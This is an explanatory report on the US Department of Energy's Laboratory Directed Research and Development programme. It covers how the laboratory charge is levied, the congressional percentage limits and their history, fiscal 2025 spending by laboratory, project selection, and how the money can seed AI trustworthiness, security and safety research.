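# Laboratory Directed Research and Development as seed money for AI safety research

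## What is Laboratory Directed Research and Development, and where does the money come from?

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) lets the directors of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories spend part of their laboratories' money on research the laboratories choose themselves. Federal programme offices and outside customers request and pay for most of the work at a national laboratory. Under LDRD, the laboratory's own scientists propose projects, the laboratory decides which to accept, and the money comes from a charge on its other work. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

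LDRD projects cover a wide range of subjects. *Federal Research* (2004), a study by Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives two older examples. A project at Sandia National Laboratories produced a material that separates radioactive caesium from other waste, and one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory helped develop a portable neutron source for finding hidden explosives. More recently, some of the money has gone to artificial intelligence, including research on whether people are right to rely on AI systems as much as they do and how an attacker could make those systems fail. The laboratories chose that research themselves. LDRD is of interest as seed money because it can fund an idea in this way before any sponsor has a programme for it.

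### Government laboratories run by contractors

The national laboratories do research for the Department of Energy, and for the rest of the government when they have skills that others lack. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The others range from Oak Ridge, which works across many sciences, to Fermilab, which mainly runs a particle accelerator.

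In nearly every case the government owns the laboratory and a contractor runs it. Sixteen of the 17 are federally funded research and development centres, which are contractor-managed research organisations that depend on federal support. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background study for Congress, counts 41 such centres across the government. The exception among the Department's laboratories is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run directly.

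The Department hires a contractor to run a laboratory under a management and operating contract. The government sets the research objectives and keeps controls over security, safety and spending, while the contractor hires the staff and manages daily operations. The model goes back to the Manhattan Project, and the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains it as a way to recruit the best scientists and engineers quickly. It still serves that purpose, since many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not bind a contractor. The contractors include universities (Stanford at the SLAC accelerator laboratory, the University of California at Lawrence Berkeley) and research organisations such as Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Contracts run for up to five years, but the government can renew them. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest has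 operated under the same contract since 1964.

The Department governs LDRD through an internal order, which binds a laboratory because the laboratory's contract includes it. The Department approved the current order on 5 August 2026, and Fermilab's contract lists it among its directives with a date of 18 August.

A laboratory that did only what its sponsors ordered would have trouble pursuing new ideas. Sponsors pay for work they already know they want, so a scientist with an untested idea in a field that no programme covers has no source of funding. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime laboratories, recognised this and let them spend some research money at their own discretion from the beginning. It wanted them to stay intellectually vital, respond immediately to new developments in science, and keep their best people. The DOE Office of Science's *Laboratory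 Directed Research and Development (LDRD)* lists much the same aims for the Department today: agility, scientific vitality and workforce development.

LDRD's importance for recruiting and keeping scientists varies by laboratory. In 2004, managers at the four laboratories that mainly did nuclear weapons and environmental clean-up research told GAO that LDRD was vital for recruiting and keeping top scientists. Managers at five laboratories devoted mainly to basic science called it important but less so. All these managers work for laboratories that receive the money, but the difference between the two groups is plausible. A physicist who wants to publish openly has less reason to join a weapons laboratory, and the freedom to pursue their own ideas is one thing such a laboratory can offer.

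### Origins

For about three decades, discretionary research rested on custom and the Commission's general powers. Congress specifically authorized it in 1977, in an act covering the Energy Research and Development Administration, the Department's predecessor. With the agency's approval, a laboratory could use "a reasonable amount of its operating budget" for projects its employees suggested, up to the pilot stage of development. The act did not define "reasonable", and GAO's *Better DOE Controls Needed Over Contractors' Discretionary R&D Funds* (1990) found only hints of its meaning in the legislative history. The House had wanted a limit of half of one percent in an earlier version of the bill, and the conference report on that version described the intended funding as "very modest". Laboratories used various names for the work, and the Department of Energy's *Legislative History* includes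 "seed money" among them.

Two advisory panels then argued for more discretionary funding. The Energy Research Advisory Board proposed in 1982 that each laboratory director control 1 to 2 percent of the laboratory's budget, and in 1985 it raised the figure to 5 to 10 percent. In 1983 a White House panel under David Packard recommended the same 5 to 10 percent for all 700 or so federal laboratories. Both panels thought discretion would make the laboratories perform better. GAO did not think this settled the matter, because neither panel had drawn on the Department's own experience with such research, and the Department had never compared the benefits of that research with those of the programme work it displaced.

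The Department formalised the practice as the Exploratory Research and Development Program. It dates this to 1985 in its own reports, but GAO traces it to a revised order of 13 December 1983 and lists spending under the programme from fiscal 1984, so the programme probably began earlier than the Department reports. The laboratories still raised the money in different ways. In fiscal 1988, Sandia charged only customers outside the Department, at 5 percent, and raised about 1.3 percent of its operating budget. Livermore charged all its work and raised about 2 percent. Los Alamos also charged all its work, but at more than 7 percent, and classed most of the proceeds as "Basic Research", which it and the Department treated separately.

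In 1991 the Department replaced this patchwork with common policies and the name Laboratory Directed Research and Development. (GAO dates the change to fiscal 1992, which began in October 1991.) Congress had meanwhile written a definition into law for laboratories with national security funding. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025) still defines the work as creative and innovative research that a laboratory's director selects "for the purpose of maintaining the vitality of the laboratory" in scientific fields related to defence. The Department also applies the idea to its energy and science laboratories.

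### How the charge works

Congress appropriates money for nuclear weapons, physics, energy research and other programs, and LDRD money comes out of those sums once they reach a laboratory. Congress does not appropriate a separate sum for LDRD.

The laboratory first calculates its cost base, which is its operating and capital equipment spending for the year. The base includes work for customers outside the Department but excludes LDRD itself and line-item construction, the large building projects that Congress funds individually. The laboratory then decides how much to spend on LDRD, up to a legal maximum, and divides that amount by the cost base to get the LDRD rate. It adds that percentage to the cost of all the work in the base and pools the proceeds, which the director divides among the chosen projects. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), the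 current order, requires a uniform rate, so a laboratory cannot charge a favoured programme less and make up the difference from another.

Sandia's LDRD rate in fiscal 2025 was 5.48 percent. A customer whose job had a base cost of $1 million therefore paid $1,054,800, of which about $54,800 went to LDRD. But many customers have a fixed budget. If $1 million has to cover both the job and the charge, about $948,000 ($1,000,000 ÷ 1.0548) goes to the job and the remaining $52,000 goes to LDRD. A higher rate leaves less money for the work that sponsors ordered, which is why some in Congress have called it a tax.

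LDRD is accounted for as overhead, the costs that a laboratory spreads across all its projects. Unlike other overhead, it pays for research rather than administration, and the law forbids laboratories to charge their general and administrative costs to LDRD projects. Under the Department of Energy's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022), a chapter of its financial handbook, when one laboratory does work for another, only the laboratory doing the work applies its LDRD rate, so LDRD is not charged twice on the same cost. At the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory, LDRD money comes instead from a special account, into which the Secretary of Energy may deposit part of the laboratory's funds.

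Customers outside the Department also pay the charge. Their work, known as Strategic Partnership Projects, made up $4.0 billion of the $23.7 billion base in fiscal 2025. Applying each laboratory's rate to its outside work gives an estimate of $174 million from these customers, or about 17 percent of all LDRD money. Sandia accounts for about $77 million of that, mostly because it does so much work for the Department of Defense.

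Money that Congress appropriated for the Navy, for example, can support research chosen by a laboratory director in New Mexico. GAO found this lawful in 2004. The Department must recover its full costs when it works for another agency, and LDRD is one of those costs. GAO compared the Department to a private firm, which covers its running costs out of its prices and is not thereby "spending" its customer's appropriation. The comparison is adequate as a legal argument, but it is a weaker argument that the arrangement is a good one, because a private firm's customers can usually go elsewhere.

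GAO found only one other federal laboratory that charged outside agencies for a programme like LDRD: NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, at a rate of 0.025 percent. Lincoln Laboratory, which works for the Air Force, had a similar research fund of about $25 million a year, but Congress appropriated that money directly.

### The size of the programme

The Department of Energy publishes costs for each laboratory every year. The table shows the fiscal 2025 figures in order of LDRD spending. The last column is the LDRD cost divided by the number of projects.

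| Laboratory | Cost base ($ million) | LDRD cost ($ million) | LDRD rate | Projects | Cost per project ($ thousand) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sandia | 4,842.66 | 265.38 | 5.48% | 536 | 495 |
| Los Alamos | 4,101.39 | 227.31 | 5.54% | 443 | 513 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 2,985.65 | 176.78 | 5.92% | 247 | 716 |
| Oak Ridge | 2,127.09 | 65.35 | 3.07% | 217 | 301 |
| Idaho | 1,967.15 | 57.71 | 2.93% | 156 | 370 |
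| Pacific Northwest | 1,582.58 | 47.35 | 2.99% | 229 | 207 |
| National Renewable Energy | 891.15 | 34.33 | 3.85% | 138 | 249 |
| Argonne | 1,205.70 | 34.21 | 2.84% | 191 | 179 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 1,208.20 | 29.33 | 2.43% | 121 | 242 |
| Brookhaven | 729.30 | 26.01 | 3.57% | 96 | 271 |
| SLAC | 579.02 | 11.93 | 2.06% | 68 | 175 |
| Savannah River | 355.80 | 10.54 | 2.96% | 71 | 148 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 150.51 | 8.88 | 5.90% | 43 | 207 |
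| National Energy Technology | 275.40 | 3.12 | 1.13% | 33 | 95 |
| Fermilab | 407.54 | 3.03 | 0.74% | 28 | 108 |
| Thomas Jefferson | 209.84 | 2.91 | 1.39% | 15 | 194 |
| Ames | 68.16 | 2.67 | 3.92% | 16 | 167 |
| All 17 | 23,687.14 | 1,006.84 | 4.25% | 2,648 | 380 |

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore together spent $669 million, about two thirds of the total, although they have only half of the cost base. Their combined rate was 5.6 percent, against 2.9 percent for the other 14 laboratories. Spending used to be more concentrated. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001) put the share of the three largest laboratories at nearly three quarters. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted the same split in rates in the fiscal 2016 figures. The weapons laboratories were consistently above 5 percent, and the small, specialised laboratories, some of them new to LDRD, were far below. But a small laboratory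 can have a high rate. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which studies little besides fusion, charges 5.9 percent.

Anyone looking for AI safety research will therefore find most of the money at the weapons laboratories. Their projects are also larger, averaging $546,000 each for the year, compared with $237,000 elsewhere.

Projects may normally last up to 36 months, so one that spent the overall average of $380,000 a year for three years would cost about $1.1 million. That pays for a few researchers and their computing but falls far short of funding a standing programme.

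Spending has nearly doubled in little more than a decade. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports* list $527 million and 1,662 projects for fiscal 2014. By fiscal 2025, spending had risen by 91 percent and the number of projects by 59 percent. Until 2021 the growth came from more projects, and the average cost per project stayed between about $297,000 and $317,000 a year. Since then the number of projects has risen by only a tenth, while the average cost has risen by about a quarter. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which probably explains much of the later rise. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists $986 million and 2,649 projects, one more than in 2025, so growth had nearly stopped by then.

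LDRD's share of laboratory funding has not risen over the long run. A GAO table puts it at 4.5 percent in fiscal 2003, slightly above the 4.25 percent of 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only nine laboratories took part in 2003 and several that joined later have very low rates. But LDRD has grown mainly because laboratory budgets have grown, and it is charged as a percentage of them. It can therefore rise without anyone deciding that discretionary research deserves more.

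Four nuclear weapons production plants and the Nevada National Security Site have similar programs, which cost another $114 million and $16 million, respectively, in fiscal 2025.

### AI trustworthiness, AI security and AI safety work

None of these figures shows how much went to AI safety. The Department's report divides LDRD spending by laboratory and sorts the projects' relevance only into defence, non-defence and homeland security. A count of AI safety work has to start from the individual projects, and the result will depend heavily on how one defines AI safety.

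A trustworthy AI system is one that people have good reason to rely on because it is accurate, robust and explainable, and its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model examines X-ray images of a hundred welds and gives each weld a 90 percent probability of being sound. Trustworthiness researchers would check whether about ninety of the welds are sound, and whether the probabilities are still accurate when the images come from a different machine.

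AI security is the protection of AI systems against deliberate attack. For example, an attacker could get a cracked weld through an AI inspection by altering a few pixels of its image so that the model classifies the weld as sound, or by adding mislabelled images to the model's training data. Researchers in AI security look for such weaknesses and ways to fix them.

The two overlap in robustness, which means that a model keeps working when its inputs change, but they differ in where the change comes from. A dusty lens produces errors more or less at random, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. A model can therefore do very well on ordinary images, including dusty ones, and still fail on nearly every image an attacker has prepared. Good results in one kind of test are weak evidence about the other, and a model that nobody can tamper with may still be overconfident.

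AI safety work is the umbrella term for research on trustworthiness, security, and the prevention of serious harm from AI. Such harm can occur even when a model is neither faulty nor under attack. For example, a chatbot that gives a would-be poisoner a correct recipe for a nerve agent is accurate and perhaps well calibrated. AI safety work includes testing whether a model will do this and finding ways to stop it.

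Much AI research at the laboratories is not AI safety research. Using a model to predict the strength of an alloy is AI applied to materials science. Using one to spot faults in a reactor serves nuclear safety, but it becomes AI safety work only if the researchers also study whether operators should trust the model's warnings. Many projects combine applied AI with AI safety research, and a one-paragraph project summary often lacks the detail needed to classify them.

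## How much may a laboratory spend, and why does Congress limit it?

Congress limits LDRD to a percentage of a laboratory's funding. The limit is now 6 percent for most of the Department's laboratories. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which the law calls national security laboratories, must instead put 5 to 7 percent of the national security money they get from the Department into LDRD. Congress has changed the percentages five times since it first set one in 1990. The percentages are hard to compare across years because LDRD projects had to pay for general overhead in some years and not in others.

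Congress sets the limits in two kinds of legislation. The armed services committees write the defence authorization acts, which set policy for the nuclear weapons programmes. The appropriations committees write the energy and water acts, which provide the Department's money each year.

| Fiscal year | Limit | Type of act | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6% maximum | Defence authorization | Laboratories with national security funding |
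| 2000 | 4% maximum | Appropriations | All laboratories with LDRD |
| 2001 | 6% maximum | Appropriations | All laboratories with LDRD |
| 2006 | 8% maximum | Appropriations | All contractor-run laboratories |
| 2014 | 6% maximum | Appropriations | All contractor-run laboratories |
| 2016 | 5% minimum, 7% maximum | Defence authorization | National security money at the three national security laboratories |

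The 1991 limit came with the legal definition of LDRD and replaced a "reasonable amount" with a number. The appropriations committees cut the limit to 4 percent for fiscal 2000, and the House committee tried to keep it there for 2001. The Department of Energy expected to spend $300 million on LDRD in fiscal 2001. The House committee's limit would have allowed about $200 million, according to its report on the bill, which the Department reprints.

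House and Senate negotiators settled on a limit of 6 percent. In return, they told the Department's chief financial officer to report each laboratory's LDRD spending every year, including figures for salaries, equipment and travel.

### The "tax" objection and the replies to it

Besides wanting a lower limit, the House committee objected that laboratories took LDRD money from every programme's budget before anyone had weighed it against other work, which put LDRD in "a completely protected funding category". It told the Department to request the money as a separate line in each appropriation account, so that Congress could compare LDRD with everything else it funded.

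A separate budget line would have made the programme easier to see, and the laboratories could still have chosen the projects. But it would also have exposed the total to cuts every year, and research that no sponsor has asked for is easy to cut. The disagreement is about whether discretionary research should have to compete for funding. One side argues that competition favours work whose value is already clear, the other that a protected budget can grow too large without anyone noticing. The negotiators left out the separate line, but the percentage limit partly serves the same purpose, because sponsors know from it the most they can lose.

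For fiscal 2004 the committee returned to the subject and called the charge a "tax". The word is partly fair, because a programme manager cannot refuse to pay and the laboratory may spend the money on something that manager will never use. Defenders of LDRD reply that sponsors get a laboratory with the staff and skills they will need later. The committee accepted this and called discretionary research "crucial to attracting and retaining scientific talent", but it objected to how the laboratories collected and pooled the money.

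Congress divides the energy and water bill into defence and non-defence sums, and the committee cannot easily move money between them. A laboratory director collects LDRD charges from both and spends the money as a single pool. The committee saw only one obvious remedy, separate LDRD accounts for defence and civilian money, but it was "not yet ready" to require the Department to keep them.

Congress had already restricted how some of the money could be used. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on Use of Funds for Laboratory Directed Research and Development Purposes* requires LDRD projects paid for with weapons money to support the Department of Energy's national security mission, and those paid for with defence clean-up money to support defence clean-up. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 set a similar condition for money from the Department of Homeland Security, which contributes about $10 million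 a year at fiscal 2025 rates.

To show that customers benefit from the research they fund, each laboratory sorts its projects by their relevance to defence, non-defence and homeland security work, then compares the spending relevant to each group of customers with what that group paid in. The Department of Energy reported that in fiscal 2025 every group received at least as much relevant research as it had funded. This test is easy to pass because a project can be relevant to two or all three groups. If defence customers pay in $70 and civilian customers $30, and the laboratory spends all $100 on projects relevant to both, each group appears to have received $100 of research.

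AI trustworthiness research fits this test especially well. A method for detecting when an image classifier is likely to be wrong could serve weapons inspection, medical imaging and airport screening, so a laboratory can justify it to nearly any customer. This breadth makes the research easy to fund from a common pool, but is weak evidence that any one customer would have paid for it.

The amount of mixing is also fairly small, because most laboratories get most of their money from one side. The Office of Science, the Department's main funder of civilian basic research, contributed about $17 million to LDRD at the three national security laboratories in fiscal 2025, or 2.5 percent of what they spent on it. In the other direction, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department that oversees those three laboratories, contributed less than $40 million to LDRD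 at the other 14. That was about a tenth of their total. (Both estimates apply each laboratory's LDRD rate to the work it did for the sponsor in question.)

Customers outside the Department have a stronger complaint, because they have no say in its rules and often no other laboratory can do the work. In the fiscal 2002 negotiations, Congress directed the Department to tell each agency in writing how much of its money would go to LDRD. It also directed the Secretary of Energy to affirm every year that the LDRD that other agencies pay for benefits their programmes and is consistent with the acts that gave them the money.

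The Department of Energy responded by adding a statement to its standard funding documents that customers, by sending money, acknowledged that LDRD benefited them and was consistent with their appropriations. The House committee's fiscal 2004 report called this "too facile a solution". The committee's investigators had found that only a little more than half of the outside customers could reliably certify that LDRD was consistent with their appropriations acts, but most signed anyway because they saw "no real alternative".

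GAO found in 2004 that the charge is lawful, but that does not resolve this complaint. Agencies have to sign before work can start, so their signatures are weak evidence that the research benefits them. The Department still relies on such signatures. Energy Secretary Chris Wright affirmed for fiscal 2025 that the research benefits the agencies' programmes, based on "information and acknowledgments" from them. Congress also asked for an affirmation that the research is consistent with the agencies' appropriations acts, which appears in the Department's executive summary but not in the statement Wright signed.

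The notices are more useful because each proposal must now state the LDRD charge, so customers at least know it before they agree to pay.

The House committee thought the annual accounts were a significant burden for the Department to prepare and did little to resolve the committee's concerns, so it asked for something simpler. It also said it was considering a different way of funding LDRD and would take GAO's findings into account. Congress ultimately kept the single pool. Its next large change, in the fiscal 2006 act, dealt with overhead.

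### Why the rise to 8 percent was not simply an increase

If LDRD projects do not pay for a laboratory's general overhead, such as its personnel and accounting offices, sponsored projects have to cover LDRD's share of that overhead as well as the LDRD charge.

The negotiators on the fiscal 2006 act thought this unfair. They told the Department to charge LDRD projects overhead on the same basis as sponsored projects, and raised the limit from 6 to 8 percent so that the new cost would not reduce research funding. They wrote that LDRD should not fall below 6 percent of the Department's national security funding as a result of the change.

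A project that needs $300,000 for researchers and equipment takes that amount out of the LDRD pool if it is not charged overhead. If general overhead adds one third to its cost, the same research takes $400,000. The next table applies this comparison to a laboratory that has a cost base of $1 billion and spends as much on LDRD as the law allows. The one-third rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and actual rates differ between laboratories.

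| Rule | LDRD money ($ million) | Share that goes to overhead ($ million) | Left for research ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6% limit, no overhead | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 8% limit, with overhead (from 2006) | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 6% limit, with overhead (from 2014) | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 6% limit, overhead banned | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The 2006 change does not alter the amount of LDRD research at this laboratory. It would have increased that amount at a laboratory with lower overhead and reduced it at one with higher overhead. The sponsors' total bill hardly changes, because they pay $20 million more through the LDRD charge but that much less in overhead on their own projects.

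The reduction to 6 percent in fiscal 2014 was a real cut for any laboratory near the limit. In the example, a laboratory still charging overhead to LDRD would lose a quarter of its research, even though the percentage was the same as in 2001. Congress gave no reason for the reduction in the clause itself.

Congress later reversed the overhead policy, starting with the national security laboratories. In the fiscal 2017 defence act, it set up a pilot that barred them from using LDRD money for general and administrative overhead. The pilot began in October 2017 and was due to last three years, but Congress extended it to four years and then to nine. Congress also asked the NNSA to assess the pilot's costs, benefits and risks. In December 2022, more than two years before the assessment's latest deadline of February 2025, Congress repealed the pilot and made the ban permanent through the fiscal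 2023 defence act, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

The statutory ban covers only the three national security laboratories. For the others, the appropriations committees gave a similar instruction with the fiscal 2017 act. They adopted language from a Senate report directing the Department to keep laboratory contractors from charging such overhead to LDRD. Such instructions do not bind the Department as a statute does, but agencies usually comply because the same committees decide their next budget.

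Because of the ban, a dollar of LDRD buys more research than it did in 2014. The ban also brings back the problem that bothered the negotiators in 2006. Sponsored projects again pay LDRD's share of the overhead, so LDRD costs sponsors somewhat more than the published rate. For the laboratory in the example, the published cost is $60 million, and the overhead adds close to $20 million.

### The law since December 2025

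The 5 to 7 percent range dates from the fiscal 2016 defence act, in which Congress replaced the old 6 percent maximum for the national security laboratories. The act also made a minimum mandatory. The Secretary "shall provide" at least 5 percent for LDRD at these laboratories, whereas at others the Secretary "may authorize" it up to a limit. The NNSA funded about $8.9 billion of the work at the three laboratories in fiscal 2025, so the minimum guaranteed them roughly $446 million for LDRD. Congress also asked the NNSA for a briefing on LDRD's accounting practices, recent reviews of the programme and how the projects supported the NNSA's mission.

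In December 2025 Congress moved the LDRD rules from title 50 of the U.S. Code, on war and national defence, to title 10, on the armed forces, where they are now sections 6331 to 6336. A savings clause in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) keeps earlier orders, regulations and contracts in force. The Department still cited the old section numbers in its March 2026 report.

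Three consecutive sections of the U.S. Code now give different percentages. Section 6331 contains the 5 to 7 percent range. Section 6332 lets the Department of Energy authorize up to 8 percent at contractor-run laboratories. Section 6333, *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*, sets a maximum of 6 percent for the same laboratories.

The 8 percent limit is almost certainly left over from older law. Congress set it in the fiscal 2009 appropriations act and repeated it in the 2010 act. When Congress lowered the limit to 6 percent in 2014, it wrote that the new limit applied "notwithstanding" the 2010 act, which was then the most recent version. The 8 percent rule remained in the main text of the Code, with the 6 percent rule in a note underneath. In December 2025, Congress made both rules full sections on the same day, the 8 percent rule as section 6332 and the 6 percent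 rule as section 6333. Section 6333 still overrides only the 2010 act and does not mention section 6332.

This gives a lawyer only a weak argument that 8 percent is available again. The Secretary can obey both sections by authorizing 6 percent, but authorizing 8 percent would break section 6333. Congress was also moving existing rules to a new title, and nothing in the move suggests that it wanted to raise the limit by a third.

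The most sensible reading is that the 5 to 7 percent range applies to the Department's national security money at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, and the 6 percent maximum applies to the Department's other money at contractor-run laboratories. Only national security laboratories have a minimum, so Oak Ridge has none, even though it did $311 million of work for the NNSA in fiscal 2025. The government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory may not exceed the rate available to the other laboratories.

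Even the three national security laboratories would find it hard to charge 7 percent. A laboratory must charge all its customers the same rate, and under section 6334 of the U.S. Code, *Charges to individual program, project, or activity*, it may not charge any programme funded by the energy and water acts more than the legal maximum. Livermore does $86 million of work for the Office of Science, whose money falls under the 6 percent limit, so a laboratory-wide rate of 7 percent would overcharge that office. This probably explains why all three laboratories charged between 5 and 6 percent in fiscal 2025, which satisfies every version of the rule.

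Whether a laboratory is within the limit also depends on which spending is counted. The limits apply to funds that the Department makes available. The Department's financial officers certify compliance by the rate that each programme pays, and by that measure Sandia is within the limit. Its rate in fiscal 2025 was 5.48 percent across all its work, including $1.4 billion of outside work on which it also collects LDRD charges. If the limits covered only the Department's own programmes, Sandia would be well over, because its LDRD spending was 7.7 percent of what it spent on them.

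Section 6336 of the U.S. Code, *Report on use of funds for certain research and development purposes*, requires the Secretary to report LDRD spending to the congressional defence committees by 1 February each year. The Department's report for fiscal 2025 is dated March 2026, at least a month late.

Another section in the same part of the U.S. Code, *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, limits NNSA money for AI research to the NNSA's nuclear security missions, starting in fiscal 2026. If this restriction applies to LDRD, it would narrow the existing condition on weapons money from national security in general to nuclear security. A study of whether engineers can trust a model that inspects warhead parts would clearly qualify, but a study of how commercial chatbots persuade their users would be much harder to justify.

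### How much room is left?

If all 17 laboratories had charged 6 percent in fiscal 2025, LDRD would have cost $1,421 million (0.06 × $23,687 million). They spent $1,007 million, about $414 million less. The difference would have paid for roughly 1,090 more projects at that year's average cost.

This figure is illustrative. It applies one rate to every laboratory, ignoring the separate range for the national security laboratories, and treats the cost base as fixed. If the laboratories' total funding had stayed the same instead, a higher rate would have left less sponsored work to charge. LDRD spending would have risen by about $391 million, and sponsored research would have shrunk by the same amount.

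The unused room is spread very unevenly among the laboratories. About $368 million of the $414 million is at the 14 laboratories outside the weapons group. Oak Ridge and Idaho each had about $60 million left, Pacific Northwest $48 million, Lawrence Berkeley $43 million and Argonne $38 million. Livermore had only $2.4 million, and the small Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory had $150,000.

At most laboratories, then, something other than the legal maximum limits LDRD spending. Two likely reasons are that 14 of the laboratories have no minimum to meet and that LDRD takes money from existing work for sponsors they depend on. Fermilab does $399 million of its $408 million of work for the Office of Science. Charging 6 percent for LDRD would take another $21 million a year from the accelerator research that office funds, quite possibly to pay for similar research.

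But dependence on a single sponsor cannot be the whole explanation, because Princeton gets 95 percent of its work from the same office and still charges almost the maximum rate. Managers at the basic science laboratories also told GAO that they depended less on LDRD for recruiting, which fits the lower rates at most of them.

Raising the limit would therefore do little for AI safety research except at the few laboratories already close to it. A director at Oak Ridge or Argonne could spend more on such research under present law if the laboratory's sponsors would accept a higher charge.

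### The fiscal 2027 bills

The fiscal 2027 defence bill began with only small changes to these rules. The draft for the strategic forces subcommittee, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would tidy the wording of sections 6332 and 6334, mainly by removing phrases such as "this Act" that made sense only in the original laws. It would leave both the 8 percent figure and the 6 percent rule unchanged. If anything, this would add to the confusion, because Congress would have amended the leftover 8 percent limit more recently than the 6 percent limit that replaced it.

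The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate calendar on 15 June, but Senate Democrats blocked it in July because they objected to the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The U.S. Code's *Charges to Individual Program, Project, or Activity*, updated on 23 September 2026, still had the old wording, so the drafting changes had not become law by then.

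The energy and water bill, which provides most of the money, was also late. The President signed the fiscal 2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon, 2026) reported that the House planned to debate its fiscal 2027 bill in June. By August, Senate leaders had released a stopgap to keep the government funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish the text of its energy and water bill until 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year.

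The 6 percent maximum still applies when the energy and water bill is late. Congress wrote it to cover money from "any subsequent" energy and water act, so it continues from year to year unless a new act changes it.

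## How are projects chosen?

Each laboratory runs its own competition for LDRD money, usually once a year. Senior managers set the research priorities, scientists write proposals, panels of colleagues review them, and the laboratory's leadership decides which to fund. Until August 2026, a federal official also had to approve each project before work could start. The Department of Energy has dropped that requirement but still sets rules on what LDRD is for and how long a project may last.

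### The Department's rules

The Department of Energy's current order, 413.2D, replaced *DOE O 413.2C Chg 1 (MinChg), Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2015). The older order governed all the fiscal 2025 projects described below.

The Department of Energy has reduced LDRD's official purposes from five to three: scientific vitality, agility and workforce development. The five in the 2015 order, listed in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD Program Overview FY25*, included supporting "high-risk, potentially high-value" research, a phrase missing from the new purposes. The change probably matters little, because the NNSA's laboratories already organised their programmes around the same three aims, and laboratories must still select for innovative scientific and technological excellence under the new order.

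A project must be in a forefront area of science or technology relevant to the Department's missions. It should be relatively small and normally last no more than 36 months. Jefferson Lab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development* explains that the laboratory funds projects one fiscal year at a time and that a project must compete again for each further year.

The order forbids a laboratory to use LDRD money to:

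- replace or add to the funding of a task that a sponsor already pays for, or on which Congress or the Department has set a specific limit
- start a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals, with exceptions for legislation and technology-transfer agreements
- pay for major construction projects, or for construction design beyond the preliminary phase
- buy general-purpose equipment, unless the project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none available

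The ban on adding LDRD money to existing tasks protects both Congress and the sponsors. Without it, a laboratory could keep a cancelled project going with money charged to all its other customers. The rule on outside money stops a laboratory from using LDRD to start a project that a sponsor then has to pay to finish. Both rules push LDRD towards new, self-contained work.

### From strategy to decision

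Livermore starts with an investment strategy, which its deputy director for science and technology updates each year. In fiscal 2025 the laboratory sorted its LDRD research into four mission areas, such as nuclear deterrence, and seven core competencies, such as lasers and high-performance computing. AI was not a separate category. The laboratory then issues a call for proposals, and applicants have to explain how their research serves at least one of its priorities. Each area has a contact who advises them on this, so applicants probably drop or change some ideas before a reviewer reads them.

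The fullest outside account of the next steps is the *Subcommittee on LDRD Review Final Report to the Committee* (2017), from the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, which advises the Department on computing research. The committee's reviewers visited Berkeley, Livermore, Oak Ridge and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and found that laboratories often asked for a short preliminary paper first, so that only the more promising applicants wrote a full proposal.

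Even a full proposal could be brief. Berkeley asked for three pages of technical argument, a page of facts and figures, a budget and some forms. It then invited 20 to 25 applicants for its laboratory-wide initiatives to speak for 15 minutes each and answer questions for five. Proposals confined to one scientific area got three to five minutes each, and an associate director presented them for the scientists.

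Berkeley's managers also held a mock funding round, in which each manager chose projects to fund with 60 percent of the total that the laboratory-wide finalists had requested. The laboratory found that this set priorities better than scoring each proposal from 1 to 5, which allows a manager to give many proposals the same high score.

Reviewers at all four laboratories considered the quality of the science, its fit with the laboratory's mission and abilities, the Department's need for it, and whether it could realistically grow into a large programme. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory weighted relevance and impact at 35 percent, uniqueness at 30 percent, quality at 20 percent and the strength of the team at 15 percent.

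At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, programme managers and scientific leaders spend a combined 3,000 hours reviewing proposals for their likely impact, technical content and plan for carrying out the work. That comes to about 12 hours for every project funded in fiscal 2025, but the total includes time spent on rejected proposals, so 12 hours is not the average time per proposal. The laboratory's *Program Description* also gives the 3,000-hour figure for fiscal 2024, which suggests it is a standing estimate.

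Most reviewers work at the laboratory. They know what it needs and can read classified proposals, but they may know less about fields in which it has few specialists. The advisory committee found that laboratories often brought in outside experts for their largest projects but not for mid-sized ones.

The laboratory's leaders make the final choice, weighing the rankings against the balance of the whole portfolio, and the director is ultimately responsible. The advisory committee judged these procedures fair and well managed. But its reviewers relied heavily on presentations and documents from the laboratories, so their report is better evidence of how the process is designed than of how well it picks projects.

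### Federal concurrence and later reviews

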